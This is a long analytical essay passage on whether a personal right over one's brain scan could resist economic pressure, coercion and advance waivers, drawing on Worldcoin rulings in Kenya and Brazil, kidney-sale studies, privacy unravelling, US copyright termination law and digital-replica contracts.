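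Hiding copies could avoid a tax on them, so Hanson found it hard to imagine regulation raising the wages of emulations to more than ten times their natural level. He also noted that, if each copy is counted separately, the tax might take money from the poor and give it to the relatively rich. Hughes preferred a basic income and transfers from rich to poor, whoever they turned out to be. Hanson asked him to say who the poor were, since a thousand copies of Ann might each earn barely enough to keep running and yet be wealthy if counted as a single clan.

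Shares and taxes would spread money much more widely than fees for scans, but they would do less to spread control. A citizen who receives $1,600 in dividends has no say over what the interior ministry does with its copies, and a tax that a ruler pays on his own army goes back into his treasury.

### If AI does the work more cheaply

The argument so far assumes that a host can get no better worker than a copy of some human. In 1994 Hanson wrote that the era of emulations would end once human-level artificial intelligence could run on hardware at a competitive cost. He assumed that emulation would come well before such AI, and told io9 that AI might take two to four centuries at the pace older researchers had described to him. Progress since then has made that estimate hard to defend.

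Competition from an AI system limits Ann's fee in the same way. If a system does customs work worth $100,000 and costs $5,000 to run, a host gains $95,000 from it, but only $80,000 from a copy of Ann, even if she charges nothing. Her work would have to be worth more than $115,000 before she could charge a fee. A worse system that did work worth $60,000 for the same $5,000 would not affect her fee, because the host would gain only $55,000 from it, less than it gets from Bea.

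*AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025), an essay for the research organisation Epoch AI, explains why such rivals might eventually set the price of all labour. Barnett treats AI systems that can replace workers in every task as additions to the labour supply. When labour grows faster than factories, roads and other capital, each extra worker adds less output, so wages fall. He thinks new technology could outweigh this effect for many years and may well raise wages at first, but he expects innovation to slow in the long run while land and energy remain scarce. People cannot work for long for less than the cost of their food, but AI systems need only enough energy to run. Barnett guesses there is a one in three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within a hundred.

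He also rejects the reassurance that people will always be relatively better at something. That may guarantee Ann a job, but it doesn't determine how much the job pays. An emulation would be in a similar position, because it needs computers that AI systems could use instead. If the AI systems produced more per computer, their owners could outbid Ann's host for the hardware.

Barnett mentions that people may prefer to hire humans and may at first hesitate to trust AI. Ann's scan would keep its value with clients who wanted Ann herself, as a patient might want the doctor who had treated her for twenty years, because neither Bea nor a machine could replace Ann for them. But a ruler looking for police does not need anyone in particular. If he trusts AI to obey him, he has no use for anybody's scan, and if he doesn't, he needs a scan from only one volunteer.

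## Selling the right under economic pressure, and coercion

A ruler looking for one volunteer may find one among people who don't admire the ruler, since someone behind on the rent may agree for the money and someone with a family may agree out of fear. The fourth premise is that people keep and use the right over their scans, so it depends on what they do when they are poor or frightened.

### Four ways to get a signature

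Suppose Ann could end up signing the same licence in four different situations.

An attractive offer leaves a person free to refuse. Suppose Ann has a secure job and a company offers her $2 million for the rights to her brain scan. Because she would lose nothing she already has by refusing, her consent is sound. A large sum can tempt people to skim over the risks, but the remedy is better information and time to think rather than a smaller payment.

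An exploitative offer also leaves Ann free to refuse, but its terms are unfair. The company expects to earn billions from her copies but offers her $5,000, because no rival wants a customs inspector's scan. She accepts because $5,000 is better than nothing. A court could correct this by raising the price and leaving her permission in place. If the company had told her it planned fifty copies when it planned a million, her consent would be invalid because she never agreed to a million.

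Economic necessity is harder to judge. Copies of Bea have taken Ann's job, she owes four months' rent, and the $5,000 would stop her eviction. The company did not cause her debts. She understands the licence and prefers it to losing her home, so a court that cancelled it to protect her might leave her homeless. But her signature is poor evidence that she is content for her copies to join a police force, since it shows only that she fears eviction more.

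A threat completely undermines consent. An official might, for example, tell Ann that her husband's residence permit will lapse unless she signs. The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed in his 1969 essay *Coercion* that a threat makes someone worse off than she would be in the normal or morally expected course of events, whereas an offer makes her better off. Ann's husband is entitled to a fair decision on his permit, so the official is threatening her, even if he describes the renewal as a favour. By Nozick's test, an employer who sacks Ann to make her desperate enough to sign is also coercing her.

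These distinctions matter a great deal to Ann but less to the people her copies would police. An army of copies is just as dangerous if the person scanned was a well-advised millionaire as if they were a debtor. Rules that check only the quality of consent would allow the $2 million sale, and a rich host can always afford to make that offer.

### Paying for irises

World, formerly Worldcoin, is the nearest thing to a mass market in body scans. Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded it. Its device, the Orb, scans people's irises to give them a digital identity that proves they are unique human beings. The company behind it, Tools for Humanity, has paid many of these people in its own cryptocurrency.

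In Kenya the payment was worth around $60, which the country's data protection office said "borders on inducement", according to JURIST's *Kenya High Court halts Worldcoin data processing amid privacy concerns* (2023). The government suspended the project in August 2023, and civil society groups sued. In *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025), a High Court of Kenya judge held that the consent was not free, specific or informed. She reasoned that poor people might find the tokens irresistible and not grasp the long-term risks. Some operators had also installed the app and accepted its terms for users. She added that a single consent could not cover a broad and indefinite range of later uses.

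The judge found other breaches too, including missing registrations and transfers of data abroad without proper safeguards, so the ruling does not establish that payment alone would have made the consent invalid. But it shows that a court can get scans deleted. The judge gave the companies seven days to erase the data under the regulator's supervision, and Nation reported that Kenyan officials travelled to Germany to oversee the deletion. However, the companies had carried on collecting scans after the regulator told them to restrict their work. The groups that sued had not been scanned themselves, but the court let them bring the case because the regulator's complaints procedure was open only to people whose data was at stake. A similar rule would help Ann if she were dead or too frightened to complain.

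In January 2025 Brazil's data protection authority ordered the company to stop paying for iris scans, in cryptocurrency or in any other form. By then more than 400,000 people had registered in São Paulo at 48 collection points, according to Mercado&Consumo. Sabbat (2025), in *Voto nº 19/2025/DIR-AS/CD*, quotes a fellow director, Miriam Wimmer, who concluded that money was often the main or only reason people took part. She wrote that they paid little attention to future risks and felt compelled by immediate needs to agree. Sabbat adds that the collection points were concentrated in outlying districts and places where many poorer people passed by.

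The company then looked for ways around the order. *Voto nº 11/2025/DIR-IM/CD* (Miola, 2025) describes the company's plan to move the reward into a separate app, release it gradually, and train staff at the collection points to stop discussing it. The company also wanted to change its legal basis for processing the data from consent to fraud prevention. The law guarantees users the right to revoke consent, but not necessarily the right to stop processing that rests on another basis. The authority's board rejected both changes and threatened a daily fine.

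In May the company proposed to pay people in tokens when friends they had invited were scanned. People could send invitations 24 hours after their own scan. The authority's technical staff thought this broke the direct link between scan and payment, but Sabbat replied that the payment still resulted from collecting biometric data. Digital Policy Alert's *Board of Directors of the National Data Protection Authority upheld order* dates the board's decision to 6 August 2025. The ruling was precautionary and left the company free to scan people without paying them.

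A host banned from buying scans could try to get around the ban by paying Ann's brother to recruit her or hiring her husband at a generous salary. It would be worse if a company could scan Ann with her consent and later change its legal basis for holding the file, for example by claiming national security, because she could then no longer withdraw her consent.

Like Ann in her rent arrears, the people who sold iris scans took a single payment for long-lived data whose uses they could not foresee. Global Voices' *‘I sold my iris; now what?’* (2025) reports that some Brazilians had trouble using the app after receiving their tokens. But an iris scan can only identify a person, whereas a brain scan can do her job. World also needs far more people than a host would. Its goal is a billion users, and by November 2025 it had scanned under 2 per cent of that number, according to TechSpot's *Sam Altman's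 other startup is laying off workers*. A ban on payment in a country as large as Brazil is therefore a serious obstacle to World, but it would hardly hinder a host that needed only one Brazilian's scan.

### Kidneys and pizza

In 2001 Madhav Goyal and three colleagues surveyed 305 people in Chennai, India, who had sold a kidney an average of six years earlier, and published the results in JAMA in 2002. Ninety-six per cent had sold to pay off debts. Buyers had promised them $1,410 on average and paid $1,070. Three-quarters were still in debt, and average family income had fallen by a third. About 86 per cent said their health had worsened, and 79 per cent would not recommend selling a kidney.

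The survey had no comparison group and relied on sellers' memories and self-reports, so it cannot prove that the sale caused all of this. Later research reports similar outcomes. *Why do people sell their kidneys?*, a synthesis of interview studies, finds that poverty was the main motive and that none of the participants achieved financial freedom. Many fell further into debt, and poor health made it harder for them to earn a living. In the Nepalese village of Hokse, brokers played a central part. *The broker also told me that I will not have problems* takes its title from one seller's account of a broker's promise that people can survive on one kidney.

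Ann might also lose income after selling her scan. A kidney seller who falls ill can do less work, whereas Ann would be as healthy as before but competing with her own copies. If scanning destroyed the brain, the payment would go to her family, and the people with the most reason to sell would be the dying and indebted. Wealthier people could avoid the procedure. *Legal and ethical aspects of organ donation and transplantation* describes Indian families in which healthy relatives could donate but ask why they should take any risk when they can buy a kidney.

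A lender could demand, as security for a loan, a licence to the borrower's brain scan that took effect if the borrower missed a payment. In Overcoming Bias' *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson notes that some people became slaves as security for a loan, and that people in hard times sometimes sold themselves or their children because it was "better to be fed than dead". Using a scan as security is in one respect worse than ordinary debt slavery, because a debt slave would go free once the loan was repaid, but a lender who had already received the file could keep a copy.

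People also give up privacy for much less than a month's rent. *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (2017), by the economists Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker, studied 3,108 MIT undergraduates who had been offered $100 in Bitcoin. The researchers asked the students for their friends' email addresses and offered a randomly chosen half of them a pizza to share. The pizza made students much more willing to hand over real addresses, including students who had said they cared about privacy. Small inconveniences also mattered, as many students chose whichever digital wallet was listed first, even if another suited their stated preferences better. Reassuring but irrelevant text about encryption made students less likely to take steps to avoid surveillance.

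The experiment is better evidence about how consent forms affect people's choices than about the price they would accept for a brain scan, since nobody would sell one for a pizza. Ann might think for months about whether to be scanned and then accept whichever licence the company had listed first, with the box for policing already ticked. She would also be giving away other people's information, as the students did.

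### When refusing looks suspicious

Pressure to disclose can build without anyone making a threat. The legal scholar Scott Peppet explained how in *Unraveling Privacy* (2011). If some people can easily prove something good about themselves, they will, and others then assume the worst about those who stay silent. The people with the next-best records therefore disclose too, and the process repeats with those below them.

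Suppose scanning is harmless and an employer can test an applicant's copy overnight, for instance by offering it bribes. Five people apply to become inspectors. Their work would be worth $100,000, $90,000, $80,000, $70,000 and $60,000 a year, but without a scan the employer cannot tell them apart, so it pays each the average, $80,000. The best applicant agrees to a scan and gets $100,000. The average of the other four is now $75,000, so the second-best agrees as well. The average falls to $70,000 and then $65,000, and the next two applicants agree in turn. Only the worst applicant still has any reason to refuse, and refusing now reveals that she is the worst.

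If applicants dislike being scanned, the process may stop early. Suppose each would pay $12,000 a year to avoid it. The two best applicants still agree, since they gain $20,000 and $15,000 in wages. The third would gain only $10,000, so she refuses, and she and the remaining two each earn $70,000. The employer's total wage bill has not changed. Although all five had the right to refuse throughout, only the best applicant is better off than before scanning was possible, by $8,000 after allowing for the loss of privacy. The second is $2,000 worse off on the same basis, and the other three have each lost $10,000.

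Destructive scanning would rule out overnight tests, since the applicant could not take the job afterwards. An employer could still ask applicants for a licence that took effect at death, and treat those who declined as uncommitted. A ruler could put the same pressure on officials. Once some generals had volunteered copies for questioning about their loyalty, the others would have to explain why they had not. The right to license one's scan would then help the ruler identify obedient humans as well as obedient copies.

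Others can exploit a person's right to see their own file. British employers used to make job applicants use their legal right to request their own police records and then hand them over. Parliament made it a crime to require this. American law goes further with genetic information. Since 2008 it has barred employers from using genetic test results in decisions about hiring or pay and, with narrow exceptions, from asking for them. For scans, the ban on use would matter more than the ban on asking, because unravelling starts with people who volunteer their scans. Stanford Law School's essay on neural data suggests limits on making essential services, as well as jobs, conditional on disclosure. Otherwise a bank or landlord could pressure people to disclose even where an employer could not.

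### States and families

Governments can mix offers and threats in ways that companies cannot. In Orange County, California, prosecutors have dropped minor charges against people who agreed to give a DNA sample, a practice critics called "spit and acquit". In 2023 two Massachusetts legislators proposed shortening sentences by 60 days to a year for prisoners who donated bone marrow or an organ. The plan drew heavy criticism and did not become law. A prisoner offered early release is better off for having the offer, so the offer may not be a threat by Nozick's test. But the state that makes the offer also sets sentence lengths and prison conditions, and it could make both worse to collect more scans.

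If scanning destroys the brain, condemned prisoners would be an obvious source of scans. Chinese officials acknowledged in the 2000s that executed prisoners supplied most of the organs that hospitals took from dead donors. Rules dating from 1984 allowed this if the prisoner or the family consented, or if nobody claimed the body. A right over one's own brain scan with similar exceptions would give condemned prisoners little protection.

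Ann's family may also press her to agree. Her mother may want a copy to talk to after Ann dies, or her husband may want the money. If a relative privately tells transplant doctors that she does not want to donate a kidney, some teams tell the family only that she is not a suitable donor. A scanning clinic could give Ann the same excuse, as long as she could speak to its doctors alone and the clinic earned nothing from her agreement.

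Children need stronger protection because the people who would normally consent for them may be the ones pressuring them. Hanson expects the first emulations to come from high-earning adults at the peak of their careers, and destructive scans of "the most promising young children" to follow soon after. If parents held the scan right until a child turned eighteen, those children would have no say. The simplest rule is that nobody may license a child's scan, whatever the payment.

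### Threatening a copy

A host that still has a copy of Ann from an expired licence can use it to put pressure on her. If the host needs her signature to start more copies and she refuses, it can make the existing copy miserable, send her a recording, and promise to stop when she signs.

A kidnapper has to guard a hostage and can kill her only once. The host needs only a computer, and it can restore the copy from a backup at any time and run a hundred of them at once. Whether the threat moves Ann depends partly on her view of survival. If she thinks the copy is her, she is being threatened with her own suffering. If she thinks it is a new person, the threat is still against someone who remembers her childhood and is calling for her husband.

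Ann would gain very little by giving in. Hanson describes a historical arrangement he calls ransom, in which an owner sold control of a slave to the slave or to friends and relatives. Ransom worked because the owner no longer had the slave afterwards. A host can hand over a copy, keep a duplicate, and make another demand later. Ann also could not tell whether the recording showed a real copy or a convincing fake. If she understood all this, she would have good reason to refuse, although many people in her position would probably sign anyway.

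Conversely, the host could threaten Ann's husband to keep her copies obedient, since they all remember marrying him. One commenter on Hanson's post suggests that it would take less effort to raise a single emulation in a harshly punishing environment and then copy it, since the fear would have to be instilled only once. Hanson doubts that fear would be profitable in most jobs. He argues that complex work depends on motivation, which slavery damages, but concedes that full control may be more efficient in some jobs. Guarding a border under orders could be one of them.

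The best protection may be to make Ann unable to give the host what it wants. In 1991 Italy began freezing the assets of kidnap victims' families so that they could not pay ransoms. Kidnappings for ransom became much rarer over the following years, though better policing probably contributed, and some families hid the crime from the police so they could pay. For scans, the law could refuse to recognise any licence granted to a host that was holding an unlicensed copy of the same person. Hurting the copy to make Ann sign would then gain the host no legal permission, though a cruel host could still do it.

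### Whether to ban sales

If sales and threats both defeat the right, a legislature might forbid the sale of scans altogether. The legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin's *Market-Inalienability* (1987) is the best-known argument for keeping some things off the market. Radin holds that people's bodies and relationships, among other things, are so bound up with who they are that pricing them damages how people see themselves and each other. She would let people give such things away but not sell them. A brain scan is at least as personal, so her argument would cover it too.

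Radin also saw the main objection. If poor people are allowed to sell, poverty may push them into sales that degrade them, but a ban leaves them poor and takes away what could be their best option. Radin points out that a society that stops a mother from selling something personal to feed her children shows her no more respect by making her watch them starve. She called this the double bind and thought only a fairer distribution of wealth and power would end it. The Chennai survey weakens the objection, because most sellers did not escape debt by selling. It does not remove the objection, since some sellers may have avoided something worse.

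A bill introduced in Chile in 2020, alongside the constitutional amendment on brain activity, would have applied the country's organ donation rules, which allow donation but not sale, to neural data. Applied to brain scans, these rules would remove the pressure on poor people to sell. People could still donate their scans to hospitals, but companies could also accept donated scans and earn billions from them. The rules would not stop a ruler's loyal supporters from giving him their scans for free.

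The vote, which people can't sell or give away, is a closer model for preventing concentrated power. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that the secret ballot protects voters by taking away their ability to prove how they voted, so nobody has much reason to bribe or threaten them. A ban that made every transfer of a scan void would similarly make Ann's signature useless to a bully. But a host could still use her scan without her signature.

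Bans on sale also create black markets. India outlawed the kidney trade in 1994, but it continued. *Kidney Sellers From a Village in Nepal* cites an estimate that 10 per cent of organs transplanted worldwide in 2011 were trafficked. Because each kidney goes to one patient, a ban that stops nine in ten illegal sales prevents most of the harm. A ban on selling scans could stop 99 sales in 100 and still leave one host with a template it could copy a million times. Hanson similarly notes that if slavery were legal, copies of one productive enslaved emulation could fill a whole slave sector.

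A ban on scans would still have some value if some people evaded it. Ten thousand copied border guards would be harder to hide than an illegally transplanted kidney, because they have to work in public. A company that answers to courts and shareholders could not openly staff an airport with them. The ban would do least against governments, which could exempt themselves and have the most dangerous uses for copies.

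### Rules short of a ban

Milder rules would let Ann earn money from her copies while making it harder to lose the right for good.

| Rule | What it would help against | Where it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Licences that expire after a year | A permanent sale in one bad year | A host that keeps running the copies |
| A waiting period | Hasty decisions and pushy recruiters | Debts that outlast the wait |
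| A private interview with an independent assessor | Threats from relatives or employers | A state that controls the assessor |
| No brokers or advertising | False promises to poor communities | Hosts that recruit their own staff |
| No use of scans in hiring | Unravelling | Governments that exempt themselves |

Short licences would probably do the most to protect people who sell under economic pressure. Suppose that each year a person has a 2 per cent chance of being desperate enough to sell, independent of other years. Over forty years, the chance of at least one such year is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55 per cent. If one signature transferred the right permanently, more than half the population could lose it. With one-year licences, only about 2 per cent would be under licence because of hardship at any time. A host could still find a volunteer among them, but it would need the person's agreement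 again each year, after the crisis had passed.

The European Union gives most people who buy online a 14-day cooling-off period in which they can change their minds. A similar period for brain scans would have to come before the procedure if the scanning were destructive. If Ann survived the scan, an independent body would need to hold the file until the period ended, because a company could copy it on the first day. Two weeks might protect someone from a recruiter's sales pitch, but it would not have cleared the debts of the sellers in Chennai, whose regret came to light years later.

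In Britain, before a living donor's organ can be transplanted, an independent assessor interviews the donor and the recipient, including the donor alone, to check for coercion and payment. A similar assessor could ask Ann whether she understood how many copies the company planned, who else would profit, and what would happen if she refused. The interview could reveal that her husband was bullying her. It would be less useful against economic necessity, since Ann could truthfully answer that nobody was forcing her and that she needed money for rent.

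As a compromise on sex work, Radin would let people sell sexual services without punishment but forbid recruitment, brokerage and advertising, to prevent an organised industry from forming. The equivalent for scans would punish hosts and middlemen but never the person scanned. Sellers who did not fear prosecution would have less reason to hide the sale and could report a host that broke its promises. But a host barred from buying the right outright could still pay Ann for a promise never to use it.

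## Waivers signed in advance

Suppose the company offers Ann a generous licence for fifty customs inspectors that includes her promise never to withdraw permission. She still holds the right on paper, so the company has not broken a ban on sales, but it has everything it wanted from a sale. Such a promise is a waiver, an agreement not to use a right, and people often sign waivers before they know what the right will be worth to them. If courts enforce waivers, few hosts will offer a licence without one, and the fifth premise, that holders can limit and withdraw their permission, will be false for nearly everybody.

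Ann's copies make the problem harder, because each of them will remember signing although none of them existed at the time.

### Terms agreed before copying

Hanson sees agreement before copying as an advantage of emulations. Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, his reply to Shulman's essay, argues that a host can end copies peacefully even if they aren't unusually devoted. Before a copy exists, the person can agree to the terms of its life, including what resources it will start with and that its life will end when it can no longer pay for its computer. Hanson expects this to favour people who accept such deals calmly, but to require far less selection than Shulman's superorganism would.

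In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects "spurs" to do most of the work, often in tasks of about an hour, at a half or a third of the usual cost. A spur is a copy that someone makes at the start of a working day and ends or retires by its close. He predicts that emulations generally will not regard the end of a spur as death, which is the attitude Shulman's host would select for.

If this forecast of how people will feel is right, almost every spur will comply with the terms voluntarily, and the terms will need to be enforced only when a copy changes its mind.

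### A copy due for deletion tonight

Suppose the company has run one copy of Ann for a year. At nine on Monday it asks her whether it may start a second copy, have that copy search cargo records all day, and delete it at five. She agrees, since she expects to go home as usual. The company saves her state and starts the second copy from it. The second copy remembers having just agreed, and at four o'clock it asks the company not to delete it.

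The company has a reasonable argument. The day copy remembers making a free and informed decision and has hardly changed since. The long-running copy will carry on with everything except one day's memories. Without the agreement, the day copy would not have existed.

The argument from existence would also justify some cases of slavery. In a 1982 paper on future people, the philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who take a slaveholder's money to conceive a child and hand it over as a slave. The child's life is worth living, and it would never have been born without the deal, yet hardly anyone would conclude that the child owes the slaveholder its labour.

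If the day copy is a new person, the long-running copy had no power to promise the day copy's life away. If they are the same person, the day copy did make the promise, but the law already refuses to enforce promises of that kind. Oregon's assisted dying law, on which Nectome's plans depend, lets a patient take back a request at any time and in any manner, and voids any contract that would interfere with that right. A company that had paid Ann to die on Friday could not hold her to it. If her copy is a person, it should have at least the same freedom.

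Someone who believes in branching identity would answer that nobody dies at five, because Ann continues in the other copy. That may be true, but the day copy evidently no longer believes it or no longer finds it comforting.

John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument against binding in *On Liberty* (1859). Society respects people's choices because it values their liberty, and someone who sells himself into slavery uses his liberty once and has none afterwards. "It is not freedom", Mill wrote, "to be allowed to alienate his freedom." The argument applies even more strongly to deletion, since a slave might escape. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) takes the opposite view, that a free system would let a person sell himself into slavery. But Nozick was writing about someone who sells himself, and the parties dispute whether the day copy did so.

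Ignorance is another reason not to hold people to waivers. At nine, the signer knew what deletion meant in general but had never waited to be deleted. A host could reply that fear distorts the copy's judgement at four o'clock, and that the promise protects its considered judgement, as the ropes protected Ulysses from the Sirens. But Ulysses lived to be glad of the ropes, while the day copy will be deleted and so can never be glad that the company held it to the waiver.

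Dagan and Van Houweling (2025) argue in *Reconstructing Copyright Reversion* that contracts and property exist to help people write their own life stories, which requires some freedom to rewrite them. The law therefore limits how far people can bind themselves in matters central to their lives. Courts refuse to enforce marriage contracts that penalise a spouse for filing for divorce, and they will not order an employee to keep working, though they may award the employer money. Dagan and Van Houweling treat the later self as the same person, who must be able to change course, and they conclude that the law must not let people waive the right to change their minds.

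This argument is weak for the day copy, which has had seven hours to change, and much stronger for a copy ten years into a licence. Ignorance also matters more as the term lengthens, because ten years of work are harder to foresee than one day. A law could reasonably enforce short commitments to work but refuse to enforce any commitment to be deleted.

### Who would pay for a copy that can leave

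The practical case for enforcing waivers is that somebody has to pay for the computer before the copy has earned anything, and nobody would do that if the copy were free to leave. Dagan and Van Houweling make a related point in favour of letting people bind themselves: a person whose promises are reliable can enlist strangers in her plans.

The problem is more serious when the value of a copy's work is closer to the cost of its computer. In the customs example, a copy of Ann produces $100,000 a year and needs a $20,000 computer. If a lender pays for the computers and a fraction *q* of the copies leave before doing any work, the lender must collect $20,000/(1 − *q*) from each remaining copy to break even. That is about $22,200 if a tenth leave and $40,000 if half leave, which the others could still afford. Lending becomes impossible only when more than 80 per cent leave. But if competition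 has pushed the value of a copy's work down to $21,000, lending becomes impossible when about 5 per cent leave.

The lender can also start ten copies and see how many leave before paying for ten thousand, much as Shulman's host tests for loyalty. In a 1994 essay, Hanson suggests that lenders might refuse anyone whose copy has purposely defaulted, or lend jointly to a whole family of copies. Both would discourage a copy from leaving, since the others would lose their credit.

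An unwaivable right to leave would not end lending, but it would strengthen lenders' existing preference for pliable people. Hosts would probably not grant the right on their own. Caplan argues in Econlib (2016) that, moral and legal barriers aside, the only selfish reason not to enslave emulations is that owners cannot be sure of a worker's ability.

A law could also settle the dispute at five o'clock by letting the day copy run slowly, instead of deleting it or making the company pay for a full-speed life. Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to fall in proportion to its speed, down to about a millionth of human speed. If so, the copy could run at a thousandth of normal speed for $20 a year, and would experience just under nine hours in each calendar year. A fund of $400 earning 5 per cent would pay for that indefinitely, and the company would get nearly all of its computer back.

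If the company started a day copy on each of 250 working days and all refused deletion, the funds would cost it $100,000 a year, more than the $80,000 it earns from an ordinary copy of Ann. If one in a hundred refused, the cost would be about $1,000. A host could still use copies that were content to end, but would pay each time a copy it expected to accept deletion refused.

### The American rule on copyright

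American authors have long signed away copyrights before knowing their value. A 1909 law gave authors 28 years of copyright and let them renew it for another 28, which was meant to give them a second chance to bargain. *US Termination Rights* (Yuvaraj and Giblin, 2025) describes how publishers defeated that purpose. George Graff, who co-wrote the lyrics of "When Irish Eyes Are Smiling", needed money and sold the renewal rights in that song and 69 others for $1,600. He later changed his mind, but in 1943 the Supreme Court held him to the sale. Justice Frankfurter declined to make law from "familiar stories of garret poverty" and thought authors might resent being treated as wards.

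Publishers had been taking both copyright terms in their standard contracts since the nineteenth century. In 1960 the Supreme Court allowed one exception. If an author died before the renewal date, the heirs got the second term and were not bound by the author's promise. Publishers responded by refusing to pay authors until their relatives had signed too. Yuvaraj and Giblin repeat a music publisher's story about a studio that had collected every signature before the author died. His wife was pregnant, and the studio panicked because the unborn child was an heir who had not signed.

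The exception can produce different results for people who signed the same contract. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Vetter v. Resnik* (2026), Cyril Vetter and Don Smith co-wrote a song in 1962 and assigned all their rights, including renewal, to a publisher. Smith died in 1966, so his assignment of the renewal term had no effect, but Vetter lived and his was valid. Suppose a court applied this rule to a scan that killed Ann. If it decided that the copy was Ann, which is the view that people who want to be uploaded find most comforting, her waiver would bind the copy. The copy would be free of the waiver if the court treated it as her heir instead.

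Congress replaced renewal with a stronger rule in 1976. An author can end a transfer after about 35 years, "notwithstanding any agreement to the contrary". Lawmakers explained that authors had little bargaining power and that nobody could know a work's value until someone had exploited it. The Copyright Office first proposed that rights return automatically after 20 years unless the author was still receiving royalties, but publishers objected that they needed longer to recover their investment. Under the final rule, rights return only if the author serves a signed notice on the current holder of the grant and records a copy with the office, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Notices of Termination*. The author must serve the notice between two and ten years before the termination date.

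Few authors terminate their copyright transfers. Yuvaraj and Giblin found that termination notices covered at most about 1.6 per cent as many works as were registered for copyright in the corresponding years, 1978 to 1985. Francine Pascal of the *Sweet Valley High* novels alone accounted for 36 per cent of the literary works. The underlying data contain 13,291 notices covering 109,899 titles, according to Copyright Evidence's *Yuvaraj et al. (2021)*. Buccafusco et al. (2026), in *How Big is Copyright's Second Bite?*, assembled more than 150,000 terminations from 1978 to 2021 and also conclude that authors end only a small share of eligible transfers, and that most who do are already very successful. Neither dataset shows how often a publisher improved its terms because it knew that an author could soon leave.

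This is a bad record for a rule meant to help poor authors. The record matters less for a scan right, because power would concentrate around the few scans that hosts copied a million times, and the people behind those scans would have the most reason to use the rule and the money to hire a lawyer. But a 35-year wait would make the right nearly useless, because copies of one scan could staff a government for a generation before anyone could recall them.

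Publishers also found several ways around the rule, which Yuvaraj and Giblin describe in detail.

- Under American law, an employer is the author of a work made for hire, so the person who created it has nothing to terminate. Record companies routinely label recordings this way in contracts with musicians they do not otherwise treat as employees. In 1999 a congressional staffer added sound recordings to the statutory list at the industry's request. Musicians had the change reversed after nearly a year of campaigning, but the labels went on making the claim.
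- A new contract can replace the old one. John Steinbeck's widow signed a fresh agreement with his publisher in 1994, and a court later held that this left his sons with nothing to terminate.
- Foreign law may give a different answer. When members of Duran Duran tried to recover their American copyrights, an English court held in 2016 that they had broken their contract, which English law governed. An American court refused a similar argument against the composer Ennio Morricone in 2019.
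- Companies settle with the musicians who can afford to sue, usually in secret, so that the courts never decide the question for everybody else.

In January 2026 a federal appeals court ruled for Vetter, and against a publisher, that terminating a copyright grant restores the author's rights worldwide. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fifth Circuit Interprets Copyright Termination and Renewal Provisions to Apply Worldwide* describes the decision as an exception to the trend of applying such statutes only within the country, so other courts may not follow it.

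Some European countries have a rule better suited to people who change their minds. Dagan and Van Houweling note that in Germany an author can revoke a licence if the work no longer reflects her convictions, and that she cannot waive this power in advance. She does not have to wait 35 years to use it. Several countries make authors who revoke a licence compensate the publisher. A similar requirement would protect a host's investment but could make withdrawal too expensive for Ann.

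### Actors and their digital doubles

Contracts for digital replicas are closer to a scan licence, because the replica does work in the person's place. In April 2025 the news agency AFP interviewed actors who had sold their likenesses to companies that make talking avatars. Adam Coy, an actor in New York, had sold a year's use of his face and voice for $1,000. His partner's mother later came across videos in which his avatar claimed to come from the future and predicted disasters. His contract ruled out only a few uses, such as pornography. Simon Lee, a South Korean actor, found his avatar posing as a doctor to promote dubious cures. His contract gave him no way to have the videos removed. Both men had agreed to be copied but objected to what the copies said, which they could not have predicted when they signed.

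California's *Labor Code section 927*, passed in 2024, makes a contract clause about a new performance by a digital replica unenforceable if the clause lets the replica do work the person would otherwise have done in person, the clause lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and the person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights nor a union agreement that covers them. All three conditions must hold, so a vague clause is valid if the person's lawyer negotiated it and the commercial terms are clear, and a specific clause is valid even if the person had no advice.

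Lobbying weakened the bill. As introduced, California Legislature's *AB2602* declared such clauses contrary to public policy and also covered the use of a person's voice or likeness to train generative AI. The film industry's association opposed the bill unless it was amended, and the committee's amendments included many of the association's requests, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The analysis also contains two versions of the rule, which differ in effect. In its summary, a clause is void unless it is specific and the performer had representation, which would require both protections. In the detailed text below, a clause is void only if both are missing.

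The law would not cover Ann, because it defines a digital replica as a voice or visual likeness in a recording, image or transmission, and a copy of her could read cargo records without her likeness. Even if the law covered scans, its test would apply only at the moment of signing. If Ann's lawyer approved the words "customs and related security work" in 2050, section 927 would not let Ann withdraw when the company began using her copies for interrogations in 2060.

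### Consents that outlast the company

A waiver may also pass to someone the signer never chose. The genetic testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 with data on about 15 million customers. They had accepted a privacy statement that allowed it to transfer their data in a bankruptcy. The drug company Regeneron won an auction for $256 million, but a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, then outbid it with $305 million. More than two dozen states went to court, arguing that the company needed each customer's express consent to sell genetic data. The bankruptcy judge approved the sale to the non-profit in June.

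The buyer promised to keep the existing privacy policies, which let customers delete their data or leave the research programme. By then about 1.9 million customers had asked for deletion, and the consents of the rest passed to the new owner. This was probably one of the better outcomes, since the buyer made promises and customers had time to leave. If a host of Ann's copies went bankrupt, its most valuable assets would include her licence, which an interior ministry could bid for. The licence would sell for more if she had waived her right to withdraw.

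People who buy brain preservation are in the weakest position to judge such terms. JURIST's *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction*, by the legal scholars João Marinotti and Asaf Lubin, discusses a television comedy in which a dying man on a hospital trolley accepts a company's terms for uploading him and gives up his legal personhood. They note that in California, surprise and unequal bargaining power don't defeat a standard contract unless it is also overly harsh or one-sided. They argue that a court would not recognise harm to an upload as harshness, because an upload isn't a legal person, and that for the same reason the upload could not sue the company for breach of contract. The last point seems right under present law. The argument about harshness is less certain, because Californian courts judge a contract as it stood when the parties made it, when the man was alive and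 giving up a great deal.

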